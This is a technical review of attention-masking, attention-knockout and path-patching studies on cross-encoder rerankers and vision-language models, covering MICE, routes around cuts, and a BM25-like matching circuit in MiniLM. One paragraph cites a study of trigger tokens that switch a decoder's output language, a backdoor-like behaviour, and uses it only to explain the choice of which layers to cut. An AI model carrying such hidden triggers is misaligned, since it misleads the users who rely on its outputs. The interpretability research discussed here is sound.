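The team tested the masks on MiniLM and Ettin-32M. Ettin-32M has 10 layers and follows ModernBERT, a newer version of BERT in which some layers restrict attention to nearby tokens. For each mask, they fine-tuned both pretrained networks on MS MARCO with five random seeds, training them to reproduce the differences between stronger rerankers' scores for relevant and irrelevant passages. Each fine-tuned network then reranked BM25's top 1,000 passages. The table gives average nDCG@10 on a scale of 0 to 100. "In-domain" covers three sets of MS MARCO queries,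 and "out of domain" covers 13 BEIR datasets not used in training.

| Mask during training | MiniLM, in-domain | MiniLM, out of domain | Ettin-32M, in-domain | Ettin-32M, out of domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8 | 44.7 | 61.0 | 48.3 |
| Mask 0 | 63.9 | 46.3 | 60.8 | 47.8 |
| Mask 1 | 64.0 | 50.2 | 60.9 | 48.7 |
| Mask 2 | 63.0 | 49.0 | 60.1 | 46.7 |
| Mask 3 | 62.6 (ℓ = 4) | 47.2 | 59.9 (ℓ = 6) | 42.8 |

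Vast and colleagues chose ℓ as the latest meeting point that left in-domain scores nearly unchanged, which was after 4 of 12 layers for MiniLM and after 6 of 10 for Ettin-32M. "Harmless" therefore refers only to queries like those in training, and even on those, the four masks together lowered each network's score by about one point.

The effect of losing early contact between the inputs is easier to see out of domain. Going from Mask 2 to Mask 3 lowers MiniLM's score by 1.8 points and Ettin-32M's by 3.9. MiniLM still scores higher than its unmasked version, but that version is a weak baseline. The public release of the same reranker scores 49.5 out of domain, partly because its developers used BEIR data to choose among training checkpoints. Vast and colleagues suggest that the masks keep the network from learning accidental patterns in MS MARCO.

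The effect of removing early contact also depends on which other links remain. When the team kept the inputs separate in MiniLM's first four layers but allowed all attention afterwards, as in PreTTR, the out-of-domain score was 49.2, which is 4.5 points above the unmasked network. So early separation helps MiniLM out of domain when it is the only restriction, but hurts when Mask 2 is already in place.

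Ettin's drop in score is concentrated in a few datasets. Quora, where the task is to find duplicates of a question, accounts for over two-fifths of it. Ettin-32M scores 79.6 on Quora without a mask, 60.0 with Mask 2 and 37.8 with Mask 3, while BM25 scores 78.9. The team's final design shows that Ettin doesn't need early contact between the inputs to recognise duplicates.

MICE fixes the document's vectors after the separate layers, as MORES does, and lets the query's tokens attend to them in three or four joint layers. It drops any remaining layers. An Ettin-32M version whose inputs meet after layer 6 scores 82.5 on Quora, slightly more than the unmasked network, so the late meeting alone can't explain the collapse under Mask 3. Each pair of scores in the next table lists an ordinary cross-encoder from a separate set of runs first and MICE second.

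| Network (layers) | Separate + joint layers in MICE | In-domain | Out of domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM (12) | 4 + 3 | 64.1 → 62.5 | 44.0 → 49.7 |
| Ettin-32M (10) | 6 + 4 | 62.4 → 61.4 | 48.4 → 47.2 |
| Ettin-68M (19) | 8 + 3 | 64.6 → 63.1 | 51.3 → 49.6 |
| Ettin-150M (22) | 12 + 3 | 65.0 → 64.6 | 52.0 → 51.8 |

The averages slightly overstate how well the larger networks do. On ArguAna, a collection of arguments, the Ettin-150M version of MICE scores 18 points higher than its cross-encoder. Without that dataset, it trails the cross-encoder by an average of 1.7 points out of domain, instead of 0.2. The team also chose checkpoints for MICE using small samples of the BEIR datasets, which it had not done for the masks, so part of the improvement over Mask 3 may come from that selection.

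MICE also helps explain why MiniLM gets worse when its inputs meet after layer 4. Vast and colleagues considered two explanations. Either too few joint layers remain to detect all the matches, or further separate processing makes the vectors less suitable for matching. The first seems unlikely, because in MICE three joint layers are enough after four separate ones. With three joint layers after eight separate ones, the in-domain score is 61.1 instead of 62.5, which fits the second explanation.

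In a follow-up, *MICE to Meet You*, Morand, Zong and colleagues (October 2026) reduced the out-of-domain loss by changing the training. They started from a finished cross-encoder instead of a network with only general pretraining, then fine-tuned it on 143 million query-passage pairs scored by a larger reranker. The Ettin-68M version of MICE averaged 58.0 on BEIR, the same as a full cross-encoder with the same training data. On LoTTE, another out-of-domain benchmark, it scored 57.3 against the cross-encoder's 58.0. The improvement is clearest on the fact-checking dataset FEVER, where MICE lowered Ettin-68M's score from 86.1 to 76.9 in the first study but only from 92.6 to 92.4 in the second.

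The second study used a version of BEIR without the items that overlap with its training data, so the absolute scores aren't comparable. Its training data also came from more varied sources, so the test sets may have been more similar to what the network was trained on. Even so, its results show that having the inputs meet late doesn't always cause an out-of-domain loss as large as Ettin's.

### Which text has to attend to the other

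Mask 2 lowers MiniLM's in-domain score by only 1.0 point and Ettin-32M's by 0.8. A network trained with this mask can therefore perform nearly as well without the document's tokens attending to the query in any layer. The query's tokens must still attend to the document in at least one layer, because Masks 1 and 2 block every other route from the document to [CLS]. Otherwise, every document would get the same score.

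The combination of masks is the reason, and a network with different links can work without this link. In *Investigating the Effects of Sparse Attention on Cross-Encoders*, Schlatt, Fröbe and Hagen (2023) blocked attention in the opposite direction, so the query's tokens attend only to each other, while the document's tokens and [CLS] can attend to everything.

| Design | Document attends to query | Query attends to document | [CLS] attends to document | Where matches can first arise |
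|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-encoder | yes | yes | yes | anywhere |
| Mask 2 | no | yes | no | query tokens |
| Sparse cross-encoder | yes | no | yes | document tokens or [CLS] |

Schlatt and colleagues fine-tuned an already trained six-layer MiniLM reranker for another 100,000 steps with the new attention pattern. Its average nDCG@10 over four years of the TREC Deep Learning passage-ranking tasks was 0.615, compared with 0.619 for a network given the same further training with full attention. The difference was within 0.02 by a statistical test for equivalence.

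They also limited how many neighbouring tokens each passage token could attend to. With four on each side, the average was still 0.612. With none, it fell to 0.560, although [CLS] could still pass some context from one passage token to another. Removing attention between neighbouring passage tokens thus hurt the network more than removing the link from query to passage, but the network needed only a little context within the passage.

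Vast and colleagues also trained this sparse design on the 12-layer MiniLM. It scored 63.0 in-domain, the same as Mask 2, but 44.9 out of domain, compared with 49.0 for Mask 2. They take the gap as support for their choice of direction. But the comparison doesn't isolate direction, because Mask 2 also stops [CLS] from attending to the document. The sparse design has to keep that link, since otherwise the document couldn't affect the score. In the MICE experiments, blocking the link raised MiniLM's out-of-domain score from 46.3 to 50.2, and then stopping the document from attending to the query lowered it by 1.2. Mask 2's advantage over the sparse design may therefore come entirely from the treatment of [CLS].

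Engineers can store documents' vectors only if the documents can't attend to the query, so they have a practical reason to prefer this arrangement. Newer rerankers use it in other kinds of model. *DoPR* (2026) reuses stored document states inside a large language model, and the decoder in *Lychee-Reranker* (2026) attends to stored document vectors while it processes the query.

### What a network can learn and what a given network does

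Retraining a network under a mask tests whether training can find weights that solve the task when the inputs meet only in later layers. A network without the mask may have learned a different solution. Suppose two inputs x and y are each 1 or −1, and the match score is x × y. Network A multiplies them in its first layer and passes the product through its second, while network B passes both numbers through its first layer and multiplies them in its second. The two networks give identical outputs for every pair. Retraining A with a mask that keeps x and y apart in its first layer can turn it into B with no loss of accuracy, but this doesn't show that A compared the inputs in its second layer before retraining.

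The results on direction show that this is a practical problem. On MiniLM, Mask 2 and the sparse cross-encoder reach the same in-domain score, although Mask 2 forces every match to arise at the query's tokens and the sparse cross-encoder forces it to arise at the document's tokens or [CLS]. If successful retraining were evidence of how an unmasked MiniLM reranker works, it would support these two incompatible descriptions equally well. When Vast and colleagues applied Mask 2 to a finished MiniLM reranker without retraining, its in-domain score fell from 64.9 to 49.7, so that network depended on links that a retrained one can do without.

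Cao and colleagues examined an unmodified network by pairing each of 100 passages with five different questions and measuring how much the passage's vectors changed with the question. The vectors varied less in the lower layers than in the upper ones, which suggested to the team that early contact between passage and question matters little. This is evidence about how information from the question reaches the passage's vectors, but it can't show whether the network uses the smaller early differences. The team also rescaled the variation to run from 0 to 1, so the result shows how it grows across layers but not its absolute size in the early ones.

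A failed retraining is also inconclusive about what a task requires. When Gao and colleagues gave the query-to-document attention in MORES random starting weights instead of weights copied from BERT, the mean reciprocal rank dropped from 0.346 to 0.272, even though the architecture, including the point where the inputs meet, was the same. The latest layer at which the inputs can first meet without hurting performance also varies widely between studies of 12-layer networks, from layer 3 in DeFormer and layer 4 in MICE to layer 10 in PreTTR when P@20 is the measure. These studies differ in task, training method and the size of loss their tests could detect, so none of the three numbers is the layer at which a BERT-like network starts to compare its inputs.

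## Cutting attention between the inputs of a trained network

A network retrained under a mask can learn a different solution, so researchers studying how a trained network works apply the mask without changing any weights. This method is called attention knockout, and it has four steps.

1. Choose a source segment, a target segment and a set of layers.
2. Run the network normally on a set of inputs and record its output.
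3. Run it again on the same inputs, but stop the target's tokens from attending to the source's tokens in every head of the chosen layers.
4. Compare the two outputs, for example by ranking quality or by the probability of the right answer.

If cutting attention between the inputs changes the results a lot, the trained network relies on that attention, provided the cut hasn't disrupted the network in other ways. A small change is harder to interpret.

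The name comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They tested two decoders, GPT-2 and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by". When they stopped the last token from attending to the subject ("Beats Music") in a few middle to upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the rest of the prompt lowered that probability by 35% to 45%, with the largest drops when the block was in earlier layers. They concluded that the last token first takes in the relation ("is owned by") and then uses it to extract the answer from the subject.

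### Before or after the softmax

An attention head turns its scores into weights with the softmax function, and a researcher can block a link before or after that step. Geva and colleagues set the score to minus infinity before the softmax, as in the masks used for retraining, so the remaining weights grow and still sum to one. A researcher can instead set the unwanted weight to zero after the softmax, which leaves the remaining weights unchanged, so they sum to less than one.

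Suppose that in one attention head, the passage token "espresso" attends to one query token, to itself and to "milk". Its scores for these are 2, 1 and 0 if the query token is "macchiato", and 0, 1 and 0 if it is "Sinbad". The head extracts the number 6 from "macchiato", 1 from "Sinbad", 4 from "espresso" and 2 from "milk", and outputs the attention-weighted sum of the numbers for the three tokens present.

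| Query token | Cut | Weight on query token | Weight on "espresso" | Weight on "milk" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| macchiato | none | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 5.15 |
| Sinbad | none | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 2.94 |
| macchiato | before softmax | 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 3.46 |
| Sinbad | before softmax | 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 3.46 |
| macchiato | after softmax | 0 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 1.16 |
| Sinbad | after softmax | 0 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 2.73 |

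With the cut before the softmax, the output is the same for both queries, so this head no longer passes on anything about the query. With the cut after it, the outputs are 1.16 and 2.73, and later layers can still tell the queries apart. In general, if w is the total weight that the hidden tokens would normally have received, then

output with cut after softmax = (1 − w) × output with cut before softmax

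Each head therefore leaks one number to each receiving token, the amount of attention the hidden segment would have attracted. In a matching head, that number is nearly the match signal itself. Such heads tend to put their weight on a separator when there is no match. If "espresso" has a match in the query, its weight on the separator drops, and zeroing the matched link afterwards doesn't restore it.

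Cutting before the softmax has a different disadvantage. The weight on "milk" triples from 0.09 to 0.27 in the macchiato case, so "espresso" takes in more of its own passage than it ever did in training. This extra input may cause some of the damage, as the shrunken update may when the cut comes after the softmax.

### Which layers to cut

Researchers mainly cut attention in one of three sets of layers: the first k, every layer from k to the top, or a window of fixed width that slides through the network. Geva and colleagues used windows of nine layers in the 48-layer GPT-2 and five in the 28-layer GPT-J. They preferred windows to single layers because information blocked in one layer may already have crossed in an earlier one. A wider window makes this less likely but locates the transfer less precisely.

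Suppose that cutting attention between the inputs in layers 1 to 4 of a 12-layer network does not hurt its performance. Perhaps no important information passed between the inputs in those layers, or perhaps some did and later layers made up for its loss. The table shows four imaginary networks, each of which has to bring information from the query to the passage. The first does so only in layer 3 and the second only in layer 8. The third does so in both layers, and either is enough. The fourth needs both, because layer 8 builds on the information brought over in layer 3.

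| Layers cut | Layer 3 only | Layer 8 only | Layer 3 or 8 | Layer 3, then 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | fails | works | works | fails |
| 5 to 12 | works | fails | works | fails |
| 1 to 12 | fails | fails | fails | fails |

The second and third networks both survive a cut in layers 1 to 4, but only the third also survives a cut in layers 5 to 12. Cutting any three consecutive layers would not hurt the third network, so a researcher who used only three-layer windows could conclude that no information passes between the inputs. The third network does fail when a cut growing upwards from layer 1 reaches layer 8, or when a cut growing downwards from layer 12 reaches layer 3. A gap like the one between layers 3 and 8 suggests that more than one layer can pass the information, but many experiments report only one of the two schedules.

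*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports both for a 32-layer decoder in which certain trigger tokens change the language of the output. Hiding those tokens only in late layers had no effect. Hiding them from layer 0 upwards disabled the trigger, no matter how many layers above it the cut included. Single-layer cuts suggested that layers 0 and 17 were the critical ones. So the decoder seems to resemble the fourth network, in which later layers can't make up for a missing early transfer.

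### Routes around the cut

Blocking the links from query to passage in every layer doesn't isolate the passage from the query, because [SEP] and [CLS] can still relay information from one to the other. For example, [SEP] can attend to "macchiato" in the query in one layer, and "espresso" in the passage can attend to [SEP] in the next. [CLS] can also attend to both texts and compare them, even if neither text receives information from the other.

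In *Understanding Matching Mechanisms in Cross-Encoders*, Vast and colleagues divided MonoBERT's input into five parts and blocked one direction of attention at a time. The unmodified network scored an nDCG@10 of 0.81 on the TREC Deep Learning tasks, compared with 0.48 for a random ranking. The table shows the change in the network's score from blocking each direction. Each row is a part that attends, and each column is the part it can no longer attend to.

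| | [CLS] | Query | First [SEP] | Passage | Second [SEP] | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | +0.01 | −0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Query | +0.01 | −0.03 | 0 | −0.01 | 0 | −0.15 |
| Passage | 0 | −0.02 | 0 | −0.14 | +0.01 | −0.19 |

Cutting attention within the passage is the only cut to a single direction that has a statistically significant effect. Ranking performance drops by 0.02 when the passage can't attend to the query, and by 0.01 when the query can't attend to the passage. The network must still combine the two texts somewhere to score how well they match. Probably either direction can make up for the loss of the other, and [CLS] provides a third route. Performance drops only slightly when [CLS] can't attend to the query or can't attend to the passage, but the ranking becomes random when [CLS] can't attend to anything else.

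Blocking everything that enters either separator also left the score at 0.81. The intact network therefore doesn't need the separators as relays, although they could be useful when other routes are missing. Cutting several routes together can do much more harm. As described above, a trained MiniLM reranker lost about 15 of its 65 points under Mask 2, which blocks several routes. That is a different network, so the two results aren't strictly comparable.

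Decoders have even more relays, because every token between the source and the answer can carry information forward. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-VL-8B, a decoder that answers questions about images. They cut links from the answer position before the softmax in all 36 layers and measured the change in accuracy on yes-or-no questions, which was 0.588 with the question last and 0.576 with the question first.

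| The answer position can't attend to | Image first, question last | Question first, image last |
|---|---|---|
| the question | −0.056 | +0.004 |
| the image | 0.000 | −0.096 |
| random text of the same length | −0.008 | +0.004 |

When the question comes last, cutting the answer's direct link to the image doesn't hurt performance, although the questions are about the image. The image's content probably reaches the answer through the question's tokens, which come later and can attend to it. The same reasoning applies when the question comes first. Abhinandan and colleagues take the +0.004 as evidence that the answer isn't computed from the question in that order, but they also found that a question placed first changes the vectors of the image tokens, so those tokens could relay it. Their experiment tests only the direct link, as they acknowledge, so a zero in this table doesn't show whether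 the answer depends on the segment.

### Three rerankers, in and out of domain

Zhan, Mao and colleagues (2020) cut attention in the reranker MonoBERT-large before the method had its current name, in *An Analysis of BERT in Document Ranking*. According to Vast and colleagues, the 2020 results showed that the query's tokens draw on the document and that the separators matter little. Zhan and colleagues stressed the flow of information from document to query and doubted the importance of the reverse flow. The losses of 0.01 and 0.02 above don't show which direction matters more, because neither loss is significant and each test cut only one direction.

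In 2026, Vast and colleagues studied MiniLM, MonoBERT-base and MonoBERT-large, extending these experiments to two more networks and to data from other domains. Like Zhan and colleagues, they set attention weights to zero after the softmax. Each cut covered all heads from layer 0 to some layer ℓ, which they raised step by step. They tested the networks on four years of the TREC Deep Learning tasks, which resemble the training data, and on six out-of-domain collections that included financial questions, medical articles and news. The networks reranked passages that BM25 had retrieved. The table shows what happens when the cut covers every layer.

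| What the cut blocks | MiniLM | MonoBERT-base | MonoBERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention within the passage | well above random | well above random | well above random |
| All attention within and between query and passage | random or below | random in-domain, above random out of domain | random in-domain, above random out of domain |
| Attention from [CLS] to query and passage | above random | above random | below random |
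| All attention from [CLS], including to itself | random | random | random |

When Vast and colleagues blocked attention within the passage, performance began to fall once the cut reached about layer 7 in MiniLM, layer 9 in MonoBERT-large and an earlier layer in MonoBERT-base. They infer that passage tokens don't need context from other passage tokens in the first layers, and that matching by meaning must happen around these layers or later. The evidence doesn't fully support this, because the cut always starts at layer 0 and extends upwards. The first layers may add no useful context, or the middle layers may be able to add it again. The result does show that the layers above the cut are enough to supply what the network needs.

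Without attention within the passage, all three networks still rank far better than chance. They may be matching individual words, as BM25 does. But the passage's tokens could also get context through the query, since the query and passage can still attend to each other. When this indirect route is also removed (second row of the table), every network drops to the level of a random ranking on in-domain data.

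The two MonoBERT networks nevertheless kept some of their performance out of domain. Vast and colleagues suggest that the networks compare the texts inside [CLS], which could still attend to both. The leak through the softmax could also explain the result. A passage token that would have matched a query token puts less weight on [CLS] and the separators, and that weight stays reduced after the cut. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

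A network that had lost all information about how query and passage fit together should rank relevant passages no lower than chance would. MiniLM scores below random in the second row and MonoBERT-large does in the third, so some information about relevance has probably survived the cut and is making the ranking worse. Vast and colleagues propose that the special tokens hold a signal that counts against relevance.

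### How [CLS] can rank without attending to either text

After the third cut in the table, [CLS] could still attend to the separators, and MiniLM ranked better than chance. Vast and colleagues therefore blocked the separators too, so that [CLS] could attend only to itself. As mentioned earlier, MiniLM still kept around 80% of its performance.

[CLS] has the same input vector for every query and passage. If it attends only to itself, each head in the first layer gives it a fixed vector multiplied by the weight that [CLS] gives itself, and only these weights vary from pair to pair. The same holds in each later layer, apart from differences caused by earlier weights. With 12 heads in each of 12 layers, the score therefore depends on the query and passage only through up to 144 weights. Each weight depends on the blocked tokens, because the more attention [CLS] gives to a passage token, the less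 it gives to itself.

If the team had cut the links before the softmax, all these weights would have been exactly one. [CLS] would then have had the same final vector for every pair, and all passages would have tied. The 80% therefore comes entirely from the leak, which Vast and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion. It is also less impressive than it sounds, because a random ranking scores above zero. In their 2025 experiments, random order achieved 59% of MonoBERT's nDCG@10. If the level was similar here, MiniLM kept about half of its advantage over chance.

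The last row of the table doesn't have this problem. When [CLS] can't attend even to itself, no weight remains to vary, so the ranking must be random once the cut covers every layer. The row is informative because it shows when performance falls. Performance holds until the cut reaches the last few layers, both in MonoBERT-base, as noted earlier, and in MiniLM.

The team then set the leaking weight by hand. They took one MS MARCO query with an unrelated document, blocked all attention except from [CLS] to itself, and raised that weight from 0 to 1. In MiniLM, the predicted probability of relevance rose with the weight (correlation 0.92). In MonoBERT-base the correlation was 0.73, but the probability went up and down, and in MonoBERT-large the correlation was only 0.14. A MiniLM trained on harder wrong answers predicted "relevant" at every weight.

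Vast and colleagues conclude that MiniLM may detect signs that a passage is irrelevant, and classify it as relevant when [CLS] detects none. This would explain why the weight of [CLS] on itself is so informative in that network. But the experiment used a single pair, and it put the networks into a state that never occurs in normal use. Some of MiniLM's heads do attend across the texts more strongly when the passage is irrelevant, which gives the idea some independent support.

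### Two images and several options

*Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026) tests cross-input attention in models that compare two images. In its multiple-choice questions, the first image has one marked point and the second has four candidates, one of which corresponds to that point. The models encode each image separately and then feed both to a decoder, where only the second image's tokens can attend to the other image. Zhang looked for heads in which the matching candidate attends strongly to the marked point, and selected 32 in Qwen3-VL-8B and 16 in InternVL3.5-8B.

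Zhang blocked these heads' attention from the second image to the first, spread it evenly over the first image's tokens, or shuffled it among those tokens. Spreading and shuffling keep the total amount of this attention unchanged. The controls are other heads, chosen either at random from the same layers or because they attend about as strongly to the first image. All figures are in percentage points, and guessing would score 25%.

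| Model and task | Accuracy before | Drop, spread evenly | Drop, shuffled | Drop, blocked | Largest drop in controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, copied shapes | 41.2 | 17.2 | 18.2 | 17.4 | 3.6 |
| Qwen, two views of one scene | 76.2 | 32.2 | 31.8 | 21.2 | 2.4 |
| Qwen, same part of different objects | 46.6 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| InternVL, copied shapes | 48.6 | 20.2 | 22.0 | 22.4 | 6.8 |
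| InternVL, two views of one scene | 53.6 | 16.8 | 14.6 | 16.2 | 4.2 |
| InternVL, same part of different objects | 34.8 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 1.0 |

On copied shapes, changing 32 heads is enough to lower Qwen's accuracy to chance. Blocking alone would have been poor evidence for this, because it pushed the length of the residual stream vectors outside its normal range on 49% of these questions, and accuracy on the rest fell by only 3.1 points. Spreading or shuffling the attention kept at least 94% of the questions within the normal range, and accuracy on those fell by 18 to 19 points. These two operations still let some information through, because the total attention can depend on the first image's content. They test whether it matters which tokens a head attends to, which is the right test for a comparison between particular points. The 32 heads are spread over layers 1 to 24 of 36, so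 the result identifies components that compare the images, but not a single layer where the comparison happens.

Zhang also found direct evidence that other routes compensate. Training small additions to all of Qwen's attention layers raised its accuracy on parts of different objects by about 35 points. Copying only the 32 heads' new attention patterns into the original model reproduced 35% to 51% of that gain, depending on the training run. Restoring the old patterns in the trained model removed only 13% to 17% of it. The new patterns alone can produce much of the gain, but the trained model keeps most of it without them.

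The effect also depends on which tokens the intervention targets. In another version, Zhang trained only the selected heads. Restoring the old attention patterns at the second image's tokens removed 5% of InternVL's gain, while restoring them at every position, including the text after the images, removed 37%. A cut between the two images would have missed most of this effect, because later tokens can attend to the first image directly.

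In *Deneb-Vritra*, Khan, P and Shaik (2026) examined Laya, a 28-layer encoder that reads a text together with several answer options. Each option has a name, a description and a marker token from which the network computes the option's score. To test whether Laya chooses by name or by description, they moved each name to another option's description. A fine-tuned version then chose the option with the correct name on 66.9% of 320 questions, even though that option's description was wrong. Blocking attention from each marker to its own option's name in layers 14 to 17 reduced this to 16.2%, while accuracy with the names in their original places stayed at about 90%.

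Blocking attention from the markers to the other options had no effect. Laya may therefore score each option largely on its own and compare them only at the end. But the cuts covered only four layers at a time, other tokens could have passed information from the other options to the markers, and two layers after the encoder mix information from all the options before the model produces scores.

Khan and colleagues also trained a version on questions with swapped or meaningless names, to teach it to rely on the descriptions. It followed the misplaced name on only 11.2% of questions, and on 4.7% when they blocked attention to the names. When they blocked attention to the descriptions instead, this version and a similar one followed the name on 56% to 58% of questions. Information from the names was still reaching the markers, where the descriptions normally outweighed it.

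## How a reranker builds a relevance score from matches

Cutting attention shows which links a reranker needs, but not what it computes from the information they carry. Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Pathway to Relevance*, traced much of that computation in MiniLM and concluded that it resembles BM25, which scores a document d for a query q as

score(q,d) = Σ_t IDF(t) × TF(t,d) × (k₁ + 1) / [TF(t,d) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |d| / avgdl)]

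The sum runs over the query's words t. The term frequency TF(t,d) is the number of times t occurs in document d. The inverse document frequency IDF(t) is high for words that occur in few documents. The document's length is |d|, the average length in the collection is avgdl, and engineers choose the constants k₁ and b.

The search toolkit Anserini uses k₁ = 0.9 and b = 0.4 by default. With these values, a word that occurs once in a passage of average length contributes 1.00 times its IDF. Two occurrences contribute 1.31 times its IDF, three contribute 1.46, and the word can never contribute more than 1.9, however often it occurs. This flattening is called saturation. In a passage twice as long as average, a single occurrence contributes 0.84 times its IDF.

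BM25 never encodes the meaning of either text. A network that computes something similar could therefore start matching in its first layer.

### Tracing a match through MiniLM

Lu and colleagues started with 10,000 MS MARCO query-passage pairs and altered the passages to create pairs of passages that differ in a single signal.

| Signal tested | Original passage | Altered passage |
|---|---|---|
| Another exact match | Quebec is a small city in Canada. | The same, followed by "Quebec." |
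| A related word | Quebec is a small city in Canada. | The same, followed by "Toronto." |
| Repetition | It is in Canada. It is fun. | "Quebec" replaces "It" in one sentence, then in both |
| Length | Quebec is in Canada. | The same, followed by one to five irrelevant sentences |

The researchers used path patching to find the attention heads that carry the effect of an added word. This method tests the direct route from one component (the sender) to another (the receiver). They ran the network on the original and altered passages and stored all activations. Then they reran the original passage with the sender's output from the altered run, freezing everything except the receiver. They inserted the receiver's new value into another run on the original passage and measured how much the relevance score changed. In ordinary activation patching, the sender's change spreads through all later layers,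 so the result doesn't show which later component used it.

Lu and colleagues worked backwards from the score. They looked for the heads that affect it directly, then for the heads that feed those, and so on. Told from the first layer to the last, the process they found has three steps. (Head 4.9 is head 9 in layer 4, with both numbers starting at 0.)

Thirteen matching heads count matches between the query and the passage. Layers 0 to 4 and layer 7 have one each, layers 5 and 6 have two each, and layer 8 has three. In these heads, tokens attend strongly to identical tokens and weakly to related ones. Attention from query tokens to passage tokens correlates with the similarity of the two tokens at 0.50 on average, compared with 0.13 in other heads. Adding up a query token's attention to all passage tokens gives a "soft" term frequency, which also counts related words to some extent.

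Heads 8.10 and 9.11 then spread these counts among the query's tokens. Every query token attends mainly to the one or two rarest words in the query, so "where" and "is" receive part of the count for "Wellesley". BM25 has no such step, because it scores each query word independently.

In layer 10, heads 10.1, 10.4, 10.7 and 10.10 pass the counts to [CLS], which attends to the query's tokens. Each head focuses on query words of a different rarity. According to an earlier version of the study, *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25* (2025), the attention-weighted average IDF of the words [CLS] attends to is 2.70 in head 10.1 and 1.46 in head 10.10, with the other two heads in between. Exact matches and related words affect the score through almost the same heads (their effects across heads correlate at 0.99), but exact matches affect it more.

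Lu and colleagues illustrate the process with the query "Where is Wellesley" and the passage "Wellesley is a college in Massachusetts". Their diagram gives each query word a rarity value, plus a soft count from each of three matching heads. The last two columns below use equal weights for the three heads.

| Query word | Rarity | Soft counts from three heads | Average count | Rarity × average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
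| where | 0.06 | 0.50, 0.78, 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| is | 0.02 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Wellesley | 0.69 | 1.30, 1.00, 1.52 | 1.27 | 0.88 |

The total is 0.93, close to the diagram's 0.92, and nearly all of it comes from "Wellesley". The numbers can't be actual measurements, because one token's attention weights in a head sum to at most one and some of these counts are above one.

Path patching also showed that the added word affects the matching heads mainly through its embedding, the vector it has before the first layer. Earlier attention and feed-forward layers contribute little, even to the matching heads in layers 7 and 8. This suggests that the heads compare something close to words without their context and don't need the network to encode the passage first. However, the added word stands alone at the end of the passage, where it has little context, so the test can't show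 whether matches inside ordinary sentences depend on context.

Another limitation is that the pairs never change the query. The added "Quebec" matches a word in the query, but it also repeats a word in the passage, and heads in the bi-encoder TAS-B respond to such repetition without access to the query. In MiniLM, the effect reaches the score through the query's tokens, so information must cross between the texts. But measuring a full mixed difference would also require runs with a query that doesn't mention Quebec.

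### Saturation comes with the softmax

Lu and colleagues found that attention to a query word rises sharply when it first occurs in the passage and then levels off as it is repeated. They count this as one of BM25's signals, but the softmax function produces it in any head that matches identical words. Suppose a query token gives each of n copies of a word the attention score s, and let R be the sum of exp(score) over all other tokens. The total weight on the copies is then

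n·eˢ / (n·eˢ + R) = n / (n + R·e⁻ˢ)

This has the same form as BM25's fraction, with R·e⁻ˢ in place of k₁ × (1 − b + b × |d| / avgdl). If R·e⁻ˢ is 0.9, the weights for one, two and three copies are 0.53, 0.69 and 0.77. Multiplying these by 1.9 gives the BM25 values of 1.00, 1.31 and 1.46. The levelling off is therefore weak evidence that MiniLM learned anything specific about repetition in training.

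The formula also predicts that adding irrelevant text reduces the weight on the match, because irrelevant tokens increase R. The published evidence is inconsistent. In the main text, Lu and colleagues write that attention falls as they add irrelevant sentences. In the appendix, they report that it rises for matching and non-matching words alike while the relevance score falls. They suggest that the attention values mix several signals, which the network later separates, but they don't show how. Adding irrelevant text does lower MiniLM's relevance score, but it isn't clear that the matching heads are responsible.

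### Where the network stores rarity

MiniLM's embedding matrix holds a starting vector of 384 numbers for each of 30,522 tokens. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into a sum of components. Each component consists of one direction, shared by all tokens, and one number per token that measures how far the token's vector extends in that direction. In the largest component, the tokens' numbers correlate at −0.71 with their IDF in MS MARCO, so rare tokens tend to have low values. *Finding Inverse Document Frequency Information in BERT* (2022) had already reported correlations between BERT's internal vectors and IDF, but a correlation doesn't show that the network uses the information.

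Lu and colleagues tested this by editing the numbers. For the query "computer science department number", they wrote one passage that repeats only "computer" and another that repeats only "science". When they changed the number for "computer" to make the word seem rarer, the "computer" passage's score rose more than the other's. In head 10.1, [CLS] also attended more to "computer". Making the word seem more common had the opposite effect, except for small reversals at some edit strengths.

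The edit changes the vector of "computer" in both the query and the passage, so it may strengthen the match itself, not only its weight in the score. In the unedited network, rarity and soft counts are only weakly correlated (0.14 on average).

The same edit can reduce the effect of particular words on the score. Lu and colleagues collected 17,537 cases in which adding an offensive word to a passage had raised its score. Reducing the word's importance brought the altered passage's score below the original's in 80% of these cases.

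### How much of the score this explains

To test whether MiniLM needs the matching heads, Lu and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with their averages. The mean score fell from 5.146 to −4.394 for passages with an added exact match, and from −1.998 to −4.611 for passages with an added related word. The two groups then had nearly the same low score, as expected if the network could no longer detect matches. But replacing 13 of 144 heads could also disrupt the network in other ways, and Lu and colleagues do not report the effect of replacing 13 other heads.

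They then tried to reconstruct MiniLM's scores with a linear regression. For each query token, the regression used the stored rarity, the soft counts from the 13 heads, and the product of the two. On MS MARCO queries of up to five tokens, the reconstructed scores correlated at 0.82 with the real ones, compared with 0.42 for BM25. Next, they took BM25's top ten documents for queries from 12 other datasets and fitted a separate regression for each query length.

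| Scoring method | Median correlation with MiniLM's scores | Median rank correlation | Mean nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | – | – | 0.510 |
| Regression on the circuit | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.451 |
| BM25 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.527 |
| Regression on random inputs | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.350 |

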